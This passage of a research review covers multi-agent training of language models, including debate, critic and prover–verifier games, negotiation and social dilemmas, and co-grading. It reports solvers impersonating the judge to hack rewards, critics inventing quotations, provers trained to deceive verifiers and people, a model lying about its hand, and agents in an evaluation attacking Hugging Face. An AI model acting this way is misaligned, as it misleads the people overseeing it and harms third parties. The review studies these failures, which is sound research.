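3. Each speech earns the judge's final confidence in that side's answer, averaged over the endings that follow from the speech.
4. A modified form of DPO trains the model to prefer the better speech, more strongly when the gap is large.

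Suppose one opening leads to endings with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and the other to 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are 0.7 and 0.4. The formula multiplies the difference by 7 and converts the result into a target probability of $1/(1+e^{-2.1})$, about 0.89, that the first opening is better. Ordinary DPO would use only which opening was preferred. The reward does not depend on the correct answer to the question.

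The control was consultancy, in which a model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. The assigned answer was correct half the time, and the consultant was trained to raise the judge's confidence in it whether or not it was correct.

Both kinds of training made the models more persuasive. The debater's estimated win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%, and the consultant's success rate with the judge rose from 36% to 50%. However, the judge became more accurate only in the debates, by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions. In consultancy, the model's skill had no clear relationship with the judge's accuracy.

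Arnesen and colleagues also varied what the judge saw:

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, written independently | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies to each other | 77% |

Debate scores nine points higher than single consultancy, and seven of those points remain even when neither side can answer the other. Judges were also as accurate on one-turn debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, as on two-turn debates. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the judge seeing the evidence for both answers, although Irving and colleagues had expected refutation to be important.

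Training against an opponent may still have discouraged superficial tricks. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before self-play, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The debaters' win rates under the original judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned to exploit the original judge.

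The experiment doesn't show that debate made the model honest. Half of the model's assignments were to defend a wrong answer, so training also rewarded skilful arguments for false conclusions. The experiment also used a judge who lacked the text, which quotations can supply. Quotations would not help a judge who had all the information but could not follow the reasoning.

### When an opponent makes honesty pay

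Later experiments let the model choose its own answer. A solver proposes an answer, a critic attacks it, and the solver earns more the more often the judge accepts the answer. Suppose that without a critic the judge accepts a correct answer 70% of the time and a polished wrong one 80% of the time. Training then favours the wrong answer. A critic who gains from every rejection will object to both, so the result depends on how often true and false objections change the judge's mind:

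| Situation | True objections succeed | False objections succeed | Correct answer earns | Wrong answer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | – | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Judge can check objections | 60% | 10% | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Judge is swayed by tone or length | 60% | 60% | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Argument is too long to check | 10% | 10% | 0.63 | 0.72 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that honest answers earn more reward when true objections are sufficiently more persuasive than false ones. A critic that is equally persuasive whether its objections are true or false lowers the rewards without changing which answer earns more.

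Elasky and colleagues tested something close to this condition without training any models. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five model pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

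The critic made no significant difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and made the judge much less likely to check the answer for itself. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to separate these two conditions from general differences in ability. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and reports that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of capability.

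### Debate training with stronger models

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much stronger model than Arnesen and colleagues had, on a harder task. The model was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The solver and critic shared one set of weights and worked on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In these runs, training relied only on the judge's votes to assess correctness, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure results. For comparison, they also trained a solver directly on the true answers.

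| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. It made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, these behaviours did not appear and accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

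The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower for stability, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. This weakens the comparison because slower learning alone could have delayed reward hacking, though it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

Having an opponent thus also helped with a stronger model, but here the critic mostly kept the judge from becoming less accurate, whereas in the reading task the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. The critic helped more when the judge was weaker. When Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning privately and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, a rebuttal by the solver helped further, although it had made no difference with the normal judge.

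It is less clear whether the critic must keep learning. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic alongside the model is essential. But they also describe work by Gould and colleagues in which adding a critic raised accuracy and optimising it added little more. That work simulated training by selecting the best of several samples, so it may miss strategies that a model would learn only through weight updates.

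Kenton and colleagues looked for cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors, by pairing each solver with critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and each critic with solvers chosen the same way. Both roles improved at first, but stopped improving consistently by about 40% of the way through training. This is some evidence that the roles settled, because if they had been cycling, newer versions would have kept beating recent opponents.

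### What the critic learns

The critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is wrong. In the early runs, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. They acknowledge that the word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

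Even with the limit, the critic learned some bad habits. It often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also objected to trivial ambiguities in the problem. It conceded often at the start of training but rarely by the end. One version of the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode that instruction. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

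The same pressure could also help. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct answers were easier to defend. They call this a mild test, since a model that had acquired a deceptive tendency in training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

Other results also show the critic exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the model in that work had largely mastered the easier problems before training, and think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still calls preventing judge exploitation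 an open challenge.

How much this matters depends on what the developer deploys. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic may lie as long as its attacks lead to better solutions. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. This describes the training signal reasonably well, but the solver and critic share weights, so the deployed model has also practised misleading a judge. This ability, like the attacker's skill in Self-RedTeam, might reappear under another prompt, particularly one that calls for persuading people such as customers or voters.

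### Arguments too long to check

A critic can also fail because neither player can feasibly find the mistake, a problem known as obfuscated arguments. Suppose a solver supports a false conclusion with 100 smaller claims, exactly one of which is false. Even a critic that correctly judges the conclusion to be false has to choose one claim to dispute, and a random choice exposes the error 1% of the time. This problem makes the last row of the earlier table a realistic possibility.

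Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the critic has to do. A round works as follows:

1. The prover breaks the question into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, which replaces the critic, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. The players repeat the process on that claim until the judge can check what remains.

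In the example, the estimator can give each claim a probability of 99%. If it treats the claims as independent, the chance that all 100 hold is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore express low confidence in the conclusion without locating the error. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular probability is wrong, which it cannot do if it can't identify the false claim either.

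The proof relies on computational indistinguishability, which here means that the estimator's probabilities need not be correct in every case, as long as the prover cannot feasibly tell them apart from correct ones. In a simple case with $q$ claims, if the prover hides an error again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most $1/q^2$. Both players also earn rewards in every round, so the outcome does not depend only on the final claim.

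This protection also has a drawback for honest provers. A sound argument with 100 steps would get the same 37% if the estimator could assign each step a probability of only 99%. The guarantee therefore requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. A long proof in which every step is essential may not meet that condition, while an argument with several independent lines of support might.

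A simpler response is to let a debate end without a winner. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* included this option partly to deal with obfuscated arguments. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, but these runs used mathematics problems with short critiques, which do not test obfuscation directly.

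### Training the verifier as well

The debates above used a frozen judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will find flaws in that source unless something prevents this. Prover-verifier games address this problem by retraining the judge on solutions that fooled it.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, wanted solutions to be legible, or clear and easy to check. They trained one model from the GPT-4 family in two roles on school mathematics problems with known answers. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while the sneaky prover tries to write wrong ones that it accepts. In most experiments, the verifier was far smaller, often with a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Each round had two stages:

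1. A new verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of all previous rounds.
2. The prover, starting again from its original weights, trains against this verifier in both roles.

Only the collection of solutions carries over from one round to the next. The verifier sees one solution at a time, so the provers never reply to each other as debaters do.

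Suppose a solution scores 0.8 above the average for its batch. If it is correct, the helpful prover earns 0.8 and the sneaky prover earns −0.8. If it is wrong, the signs are reversed. Any solution at or below the average earns −1, so the helpful prover can earn less for an unconvincing correct solution than for a convincing wrong one.

This last rule breaks an assumption of the paper's theorem, that a prover always earns more when it keeps to its role. In the theorem's game, the verifier commits first and the provers respond. At equilibrium, the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and accepted, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that followed the theorem more closely, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles developed distinct styles, and that the verifier learned to recognise these instead of checking the mathematics.

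With the first reward, the sneaky prover took longer to find a successful deception in later rounds. To check whether shared weights were the only cause, the researchers trained separate attackers against the finished verifiers. Larger verifiers resisted attack better, though some attackers could still exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until the fourth round. Verifiers a tenth of that size made training unstable, and those as large as the prover did not become more robust.

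### The effect on human readers, and the cost

The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only to get correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually hard to understand. OpenAI reported that people made nearly twice as many errors judging these as they did judging less optimised solutions. In the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and more often correct.

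The training also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people, who became worse at spotting its errors, although this result came from a pilot study with possible design flaws. When Kirchner and colleagues removed the helpful and sneaky roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, repeated retraining still made the verifier more robust but did not significantly improve people's judgments.

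Legibility also reduced accuracy, an effect the researchers call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only on correctness. They argue that one model should find the answer and another should explain it. They train a solver for correctness and freeze it, then train a translator to rewrite its solution in a form the verifier can check. A sneaky translator again tries to make wrong answers convincing.

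| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the original kind of game | 22.3% |

The translator avoids the tax almost by design, since it gets a higher reward for keeping the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. The single prover's score probably exaggerates the tax, because that prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A checkable translation can show that an answer is right without showing how the solver reached it.

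Both versions need problems with known answers. Developers want to use debate on tasks without known answers, and a prover-verifier game would help with those tasks only if the habits of clear writing that models learned in mathematics carried over to them.

### Discussion instead of persuasion

In the cooperative form of debate, no model is assigned to deceive. In multiagent fine-tuning, which Subramaniam and colleagues introduced in 2025, several copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The majority answer determines which responses become training data. Each copy trains on different data, so the copies specialise. Subramaniam and colleagues report that the group keeps improving for more rounds than a single model trained on its own outputs.

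That method uses supervised fine-tuning. *MAPoRL* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train all the models in a discussion together, with rewards from a scorer or verifier. A model can then be rewarded for how its contributions affect later answers. The drawback is that its partners' behaviour changes as they learn.

Either method could teach models to conform. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 70% of the time. When two of them disagree with the third, the two are right in 70% of cases, so the third does better on average by switching to their answer, although this sometimes discards the only correct answer. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the other two always gave the same answer as each other, they would be right in only half of these disagreements, and switching would not help.

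A verifier that checks answers corrects a model that gives in too often, but a majority vote does not. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, for instance, the solvers came to agree on wrong answers. Separate training data may slow the loss of independent views, but it would not correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

### Frozen judges and retrained verifiers

| Method | Changes during training | Stays fixed |
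|---|---|---|
| Debate over stories | The debater, and so its opponent | Judge, questions, assigned answers |
| Solver–critic debate | One set of weights in both roles | Judge, problems, word limits |
| Prover–verifier game | Both prover roles, and the verifier between rounds | Problems and their correct answers |
| Game with a translator | Both translator roles, and the verifier between rounds | Solver, problems and their correct answers |
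| Multiagent fine-tuning | All the models, and so the majority answer | Questions and the voting rule |

The idea of retraining the judge predates the prover-verifier experiments. Radhakrishnan's framework trained the judge alongside the debaters, but later accounts of its results differ. Arnesen and colleagues say the judge's accuracy did not increase significantly, while Kirchner and colleagues say the judges became more accurate.

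When the judge is frozen, the debate's payoffs and equilibria are fixed. The payoffs depend on what persuades that judge and on the mistakes it makes, so they may reward something other than the truth. The solver's target is also less stable than in Absolute Zero. A correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct, but the most rewarding way to present it depends on the current critic, and a good enough critic can persuade the judge to reject it.

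Retraining the verifier changes the payoffs, so a deceptive solution that scores well in one round may score badly in the next. The correct answers stay the same, but the explanations that earn the helpful prover a high score can change.

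## Training groups of models in cooperation and social dilemmas

Unlike debaters, who gain only when their opponent loses, two negotiators both lose if they fail to reach a deal, though they still disagree about the terms. A developer can change the balance between these shared and conflicting interests by adjusting how much each player's reward depends on the other's result.

### One negotiation game with three objectives

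Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) studied self-play using a game called Deal or No Deal in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each knows only what the items are worth to itself. They exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items it wants. If the lists fit together, each player scores the value of its items, up to 10 points. If not, both score zero.

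When player 1 scores $X$ and player 2 scores $Y$, player 1's reward is $X+\lambda Y$ and player 2's is $Y+\lambda X$. For a deal worth 7 points to player 1 and 4 to player 2, the rewards are:

| $\lambda$ | Version | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperative | 11 | 11 |
| 0 | Semi-competitive | 7 | 4 |
| −1 | Strictly competitive | 3 | −3 |

In the strictly competitive version, player 2 would rather have no deal. A player who always claims every item never earns less than zero, so two perfect players might never agree.

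In each round of training, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself. The training program kept the dialogues with above-average rewards and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. After up to ten rounds, the model's average scores had risen both in self-play and with human partners:

| Version and partner | Before training | Best score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive, self-play | 0.4 | 5.8 |
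| Semi-competitive, with people | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative, self-play | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 |

In the semi-competitive version, most of the gain came from reaching deals more often. Agreement in self-play rose from 6.8% of games to 96.4%, and dividing the scores by these rates gives about 6 points per completed deal both before and after training. In the cooperative version, the value of a completed deal rose from roughly 10 points to 13. Liao and colleagues saw no sign that the model had learned negotiation tactics or high-level strategy. Imitating GPT-4 also achieved much of the same improvement. After fine-tuning on a few hundred games that GPT-4 generated, the model scored 11.0 with people in the cooperative version, and self-play then raised this only to 11.7.

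Of the three versions, only the strictly competitive one has a theoretical guarantee for self-play, yet it had the worst results. The models learned to reach agreements with themselves, but they did not improve against GPT-4 and routinely failed to agree with people. These results are consistent with the theory because refusing every deal is compatible with equilibrium play, which means a policy can be hard to exploit and still be useless as a negotiator.

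### How ordinary training erodes cooperation

In a social dilemma, each player gains in the short term by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all players act that way. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three such games, each lasting ten rounds.

The first game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The researchers removed the game's name and called the actions A and B so that the models could not simply rely on what they had already learned about it.

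In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide three kinds of item without talking. An item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values. Each player proposes how much of each item to take, and the rules turn the two proposals into a division even when they conflict.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information. Each player receives a hidden rock, paper or scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message before claiming a share of ten coins, and the hands and claims become public afterwards. If the player with the winning hand gets all the coins, they produce 100 points in total. If both players claim everything, the coins are split evenly and produce 55. Since the player with the winning hand changes from round to round, two honest and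 generous players would average 50 points each per round, compared with 27.5 for two greedy ones.

One model played both sides, and training updated each role to increase its own score. The method extends ordinary GRPO to two players by comparing games instead of answers. The researchers ran groups of games with the same random draws, then compared a player's score from each round onward with the average in the other games of the group. Those games may have diverged by that round, so the comparison is rougher than one between answers to a single prompt.

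In every game and model family, the models ended training with the payoffs of greedy play. The best evidence that reinforcement learning destroyed existing cooperation comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where every model began above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went directly to greedy play.

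The payoffs explain why the models learned to defect. Against tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, always cooperating earns 30 points over ten rounds and always defecting earns 14. Against a player who always cooperates, always defecting earns 50. A learner that takes its opponent's current behaviour as given will therefore learn to defect unless the opponent already punishes defection fairly reliably. Once both players defect, a player who cooperates alone earns nothing, so neither has a reason to start cooperating again. The training also did little to keep the models near their original behaviour, since the KL coefficient was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.001 in the other games. A stronger KL penalty might have preserved more of their initial cooperation.

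### Accounting for the other player's response

A player can also be trained to account for how its actions will affect what the other player does next. Foerster and colleagues built this into a learning rule called LOLA in 2018, and small networks trained with it learned tit-for-tat. The computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment, by Duque and colleagues, needs only each player's advantages, the amounts by which its results exceed the expected result.

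Ordinary training multiplies the update for player 1's action in round $t$ by that player's advantage, $A_t^1$. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

$$A_t^1+\beta\gamma\,A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1$$

where $A_t^2$ is the other player's advantage in the same round, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. The sum measures how well earlier rounds went for player 1. If they went well, the update favours actions that help player 2, and if they went badly, it favours actions that hurt player 2. The reasoning is that player 2 tends to repeat whatever earns it the most, so player 1 should make helpful behaviour pay.

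Take the settings from the Prisoner's Dilemma, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose there has been one earlier round. Cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for player 1 and +2 for player 2, while defecting has the opposite signs. The combined values are:

| Earlier round for player 1 | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 better than expected | +0.62 | −0.62 |
| 2 worse than expected | −2.62 | +2.62 |

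Ordinary training would give −1 for cooperating and +1 for defecting in both rows. With the new term, cooperating scores higher than defecting after a good round, and defecting's lead grows after a bad one. This pushes the policy towards reciprocity.

Player 1's update uses player 2's payoffs, so the rule is coupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense, and their impossibility theorem does not apply to it. This does not prove that the rule converges. The developer can calculate the term because self-play gives access to both players' rewards, but would not have that access when training against another company's model.

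Piche and colleagues also drew the opponent from a store of earlier versions of the model in half of the games, to keep training from getting stuck with two defectors. They report that this made no noticeable difference to ordinary GRPO, which suggests the change in the update caused the different result.

### How well reciprocity held up

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models trained with Advantage Alignment learned tit-for-tat. They cooperated with each other and with a player who always cooperated, and lost only the first round to a player who always defected. In Split No-Comm, they earned about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation and learned something closer to grim trigger. This strategy protects a player from exploitation, but a single defection, even a mistaken one, can end cooperation for good.

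Trust-and-Split shows why rewarding the group is not enough. Players trained on the sum of both roles' scores (equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to 1 in Deal or No Deal) earned the maximum with each other, but they kept giving way to greedy players, who took the maximum for themselves. Players trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with the sum-trained players and almost always defected against greedy ones.

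Six of the eight training runs learned to maximise the joint payoff. Piche and colleagues then froze those six policies and trained new models against them with ordinary reinforcement learning. The new models learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned the most against a partner that reciprocated. The test left out the two unsuccessful runs, so it measures robustness only for the runs that succeeded.

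Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against a frozen GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave a different result. After about 150 updates, Qwen began to exploit GPT-5 nano, sometimes by misstating which hand won and then making a claim in its own favour. The experiment was run only once, and a result against GPT-5 nano is weak evidence about the strongest models of its time, let alone later ones.

The same learning rule and selfish reward thus led models to cooperate with one frozen partner and deceive another. In self-play, ordinary training had produced players that reported their hands honestly and then claimed every coin. Lying would have gained them little, since the other player claimed everything too. A model's behaviour in these games is therefore poor evidence of how it would treat a different partner.

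Cooperation also depends on players being able to punish defection in later rounds. If players know that round ten is the last, they can defect in it without being punished. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 32 points instead of 30. Two perfectly rational players would reason backwards from the last round and defect throughout. Piche and colleagues found no difference between games of fixed and random length, so their models apparently did not learn to reason this way.

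Methods that influence an opponent's learning do not always lead to cooperation either. According to Piche and colleagues, Segura and colleagues used another such method, ShapeLLM, to steer language models into equilibria where the learner could exploit them.

### Who gets credit in a team

When models work together on a task, the simplest approach is to give them all the same reward. No model gains by undermining the others, but the shared reward gives little information about who contributed. Suppose two models attempt a problem together four times and succeed once. With GRPO, everything either model wrote in the successful attempt, including any irrelevant messages, gets an advantage of 1.73. Over many attempts, irrelevant messages appear as often in failures as in successes, so their updates roughly cancel. Until then, they add noise to training, and the noise grows with the size of the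 team.

A shared reward can also allow free-riding, where one member does poor work because the others make up for it. *Route, Communicate, and Reason* (2026) describes a system in which several agents exchange messages and a final component combines their answers. Every agent in an attempt gets the same advantage. The method also rewards each agent for the quality of its own answer, so an agent cannot pass on noise and rely on the final component to correct it. This added reward may lead an agent to concentrate on its own answer at the expense of being useful to the group.

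Another approach compares the group's result with and without a member's contribution. WaltzRL did this for safety by rewarding its feedback agent for how much the revised answer improved on the first. Such comparisons need either extra samples or a natural "before" and "after", which a long conversation among many agents may not have.

*Compositional RL* (2026) raises another problem with group-relative baselines. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, but agents in different roles and at different turns see different prompts, so the group's average reward may no longer be a fair baseline.

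### Freezing everyone except the coordinator

Developers can avoid much of this by training only one member of the team. *Compositional RL* distinguishes methods that train every participant, as MAPoRL does for discussions, from those that train only the component that assigns work or combines answers, leaving the other models frozen.

A coordinator might divide a research question among three assistants and write the final report. If the assistants' weights are fixed, they are part of the environment, as a frozen opponent would be, so the coordinator's best policy stays the same during training. All changes in average performance then come from its own learning. Credit assignment is also simpler because only the coordinator is updated.

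The drawback is that the assistants never learn to ask for missing information or write in a form the coordinator can use. The coordinator may also learn to work around the quirks of those assistants and do worse when the developer replaces them. If the developer periodically replaces the assistants with newer copies during training, the environment changes again each time.

### Models that grade each other

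In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), two models with separate weights supply each other's rewards without being given the correct answers. Each model answers a question 12 times, and its most common answer becomes the label for the other model. An answer earns 1 if it matches that label and 0 if it doesn't. The models influence each other only through these labels.

The method is a response to the wrong consensus that can develop when a model's own majority vote determines its reward. A different model may be right where the first is wrong. Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one question, two models that learn at the same rate, and only one possible wrong answer. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the models' initial probabilities of answering correctly. If each model trains on its own vote, it ends up always right when its probability is above one half and always wrong when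 it is below. If they train on each other's votes, the result depends on the sum:

$$p_A+p_B>1\;\Rightarrow\;\text{both end correct},\qquad p_A+p_B<1\;\Rightarrow\;\text{both end wrong}$$

The exchange can help or harm:

| Initial probabilities | Training on own votes | Training on each other's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | One ends correct | Both end correct |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | One ends correct | Both end wrong |

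Yang and colleagues emphasise that the exchange enlarges the set of starting points from which both models end up correct, but it also enlarges, by the same amount, the set from which both end up wrong. If all starting points were equally likely, the average final accuracy would be one half under either method. The gain therefore depends on the models tending to be more strongly right than their partners are wrong. This is plausible for good models with different weaknesses, but not guaranteed.

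The method worked well. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics, coding and science benchmarks after training on mathematics problems. The Co-RL models trained in pairs, with the two models in each pair coming from different families and one of them training on reworded questions.

| Model | Before training | Own majority vote | Co-RL | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
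| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL scored higher overall than training on true answers, but for Qwen2.5-7B, training on true answers did slightly better on all three mathematics benchmarks. Co-RL's overall lead disappears without GPQA, a set of science questions on which it scored 31.3%. The model trained on true answers scored 24.2% on GPQA, about what guessing among four options would achieve.

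Co-RL's advantage over training on a model's own votes is more convincing, and it remained when Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same computing budget. Late in training, models that learned from their own votes collapsed, while a Co-RL pair stayed stable and finished about 22 points higher on a mathematics benchmark. Across twelve runs, pairs that agreed less improved more. By the end of training, two copies of one model agreed on 79.8% of questions, compared with 68.4% for models from different families and 60.4% for pairs from different families that also saw different wordings of the questions.

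A model may gain more from a partner that is also learning. Qwen2.5-7B reached 55.8 when the smaller Qwen2.5-3B served only as its teacher, and 57.4 when both models trained together. But the smaller model improved from 42.1 to 47.8 in the joint run, so the larger one may have benefited simply from better labels. Training the larger model with a frozen copy of the final smaller model would help show whether better labels alone explain the gain.

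### What OpenAI has disclosed about training agents together

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. OpenAI has been interested in the subject since at least the period after its reasoning model o1, when it recruited for a multi-agent research team. Researcher Noam Brown, who announced the team and had earlier developed poker and Diplomacy programs, described multi-agent systems as a route to better reasoning, according to The Decoder's *What comes after o1*.

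According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Brown said in interviews in September 2026 that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together. He called this behaviour very difficult to train. The newsletter also reports that, in Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), he said earlier reasoning models had trained alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their work. He attributed the later success mainly to the models becoming more general and more capable.

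These remarks do not show how OpenAI divides the reward or whether the other agents' weights change during training. If the other agents are copies of the model being trained, each update changes them as well, whereas if they are frozen, the situation is closer to training a lone coordinator.

Running many agents at once is also different from training them together, and its benefits are uneven. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did far better within two hours, but groups of 10 or 30 caught up with more time. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, but Brown gave the multi-agent approach less than a tenth of the credit and the underlying model most of it.

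### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reports that the group had 1,200 agents, which sent each other more than 70,000 messages. Hundreds of them took part in the attack, according to Understanding AI.

The agents coordinated without being told to. They formed teams and divided the work, and some accepted losses to advance the group's aim, as Understanding AI describes. Agents also told one another to wait or go ahead to avoid interfering with each other, according to The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about*. The group had no single coordinator, and Pathways AI notes that agents came to lead mainly because of the information they happened to find and share.

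Pathways AI's hypothesis that multi-agent training is the likely cause of this coordination is reasonable. According to Understanding AI, Brown described the incident as the debut of OpenAI's most advanced multi-agent capabilities, which suggests that the agents had some training of this kind. A shared reward would also favour individual sacrifice, because an agent that gives up its own task still earns credit when the group succeeds.

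Other explanations fit the same observations. The agents were mostly copies of one another working on related tasks, so they would have tended to reach similar plans and understand each other's messages. They had also learned from human writing, which often describes teams, leaders and shared projects. A more capable model may also coordinate better without practice. Brown likewise credited general capability for making the training work.

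To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare groups of two versions of a model, each version grouped with its own copies, in the same contained environment. The two versions would need similar general ability, and only one would have trained with other agents. Without this comparison, the incident shows what these agents could do together but not which part of their training produced that behavior.

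### Stable payoffs, unstable partners

| Method | Changes during training | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | One set of weights in both roles, between rounds | Rules and the value of $\lambda$ |
| Ordinary training in social dilemmas | One set of weights in both roles | Payoffs |
| Advantage Alignment | The learner and its store of earlier versions | Payoffs and the strength $\beta$ |
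| Training against a frozen partner | The learner | Partner and payoffs |
| Training only a coordinator | The coordinator | The other models and the scoring |
| Co-RL | All the models, and so the labels | Questions and the voting rule |

A repeated social dilemma can have different outcomes under the same payoffs. If the players don't know when the game will end and care enough about later rounds, both constant defection and reciprocal cooperation can be equilibria. Ordinary training and Advantage Alignment reached different equilibria in the same games, so any prediction of the outcome must account for the learning rule and the partners' early behaviour.

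Co-RL depends even more on what the models know before training. They receive the full reward whenever they all agree, even on a wrong answer, and only their initial knowledge makes them more likely to agree on a correct answer than on a wrong one.

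## What has been measured about honesty and safety after such training

Researchers have mostly judged these training methods by the abilities they improve. Fewer studies have tested the finished models for behaviour that the reward did not measure, such as complying with harmful requests or making false claims. Some of these studies used no opponent that was itself learning, and some did not update the model's weights.

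### Refusals after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested the safety of systems that improve themselves. Their main evidence on weight updates comes from the released Absolute Zero models, in which the same model writes and solves Python problems. They compared four of these models, built on 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, with the models they were trained from. The tests used three sets of harmful requests and, for the two coding models, a fourth set of requests for dangerous code.

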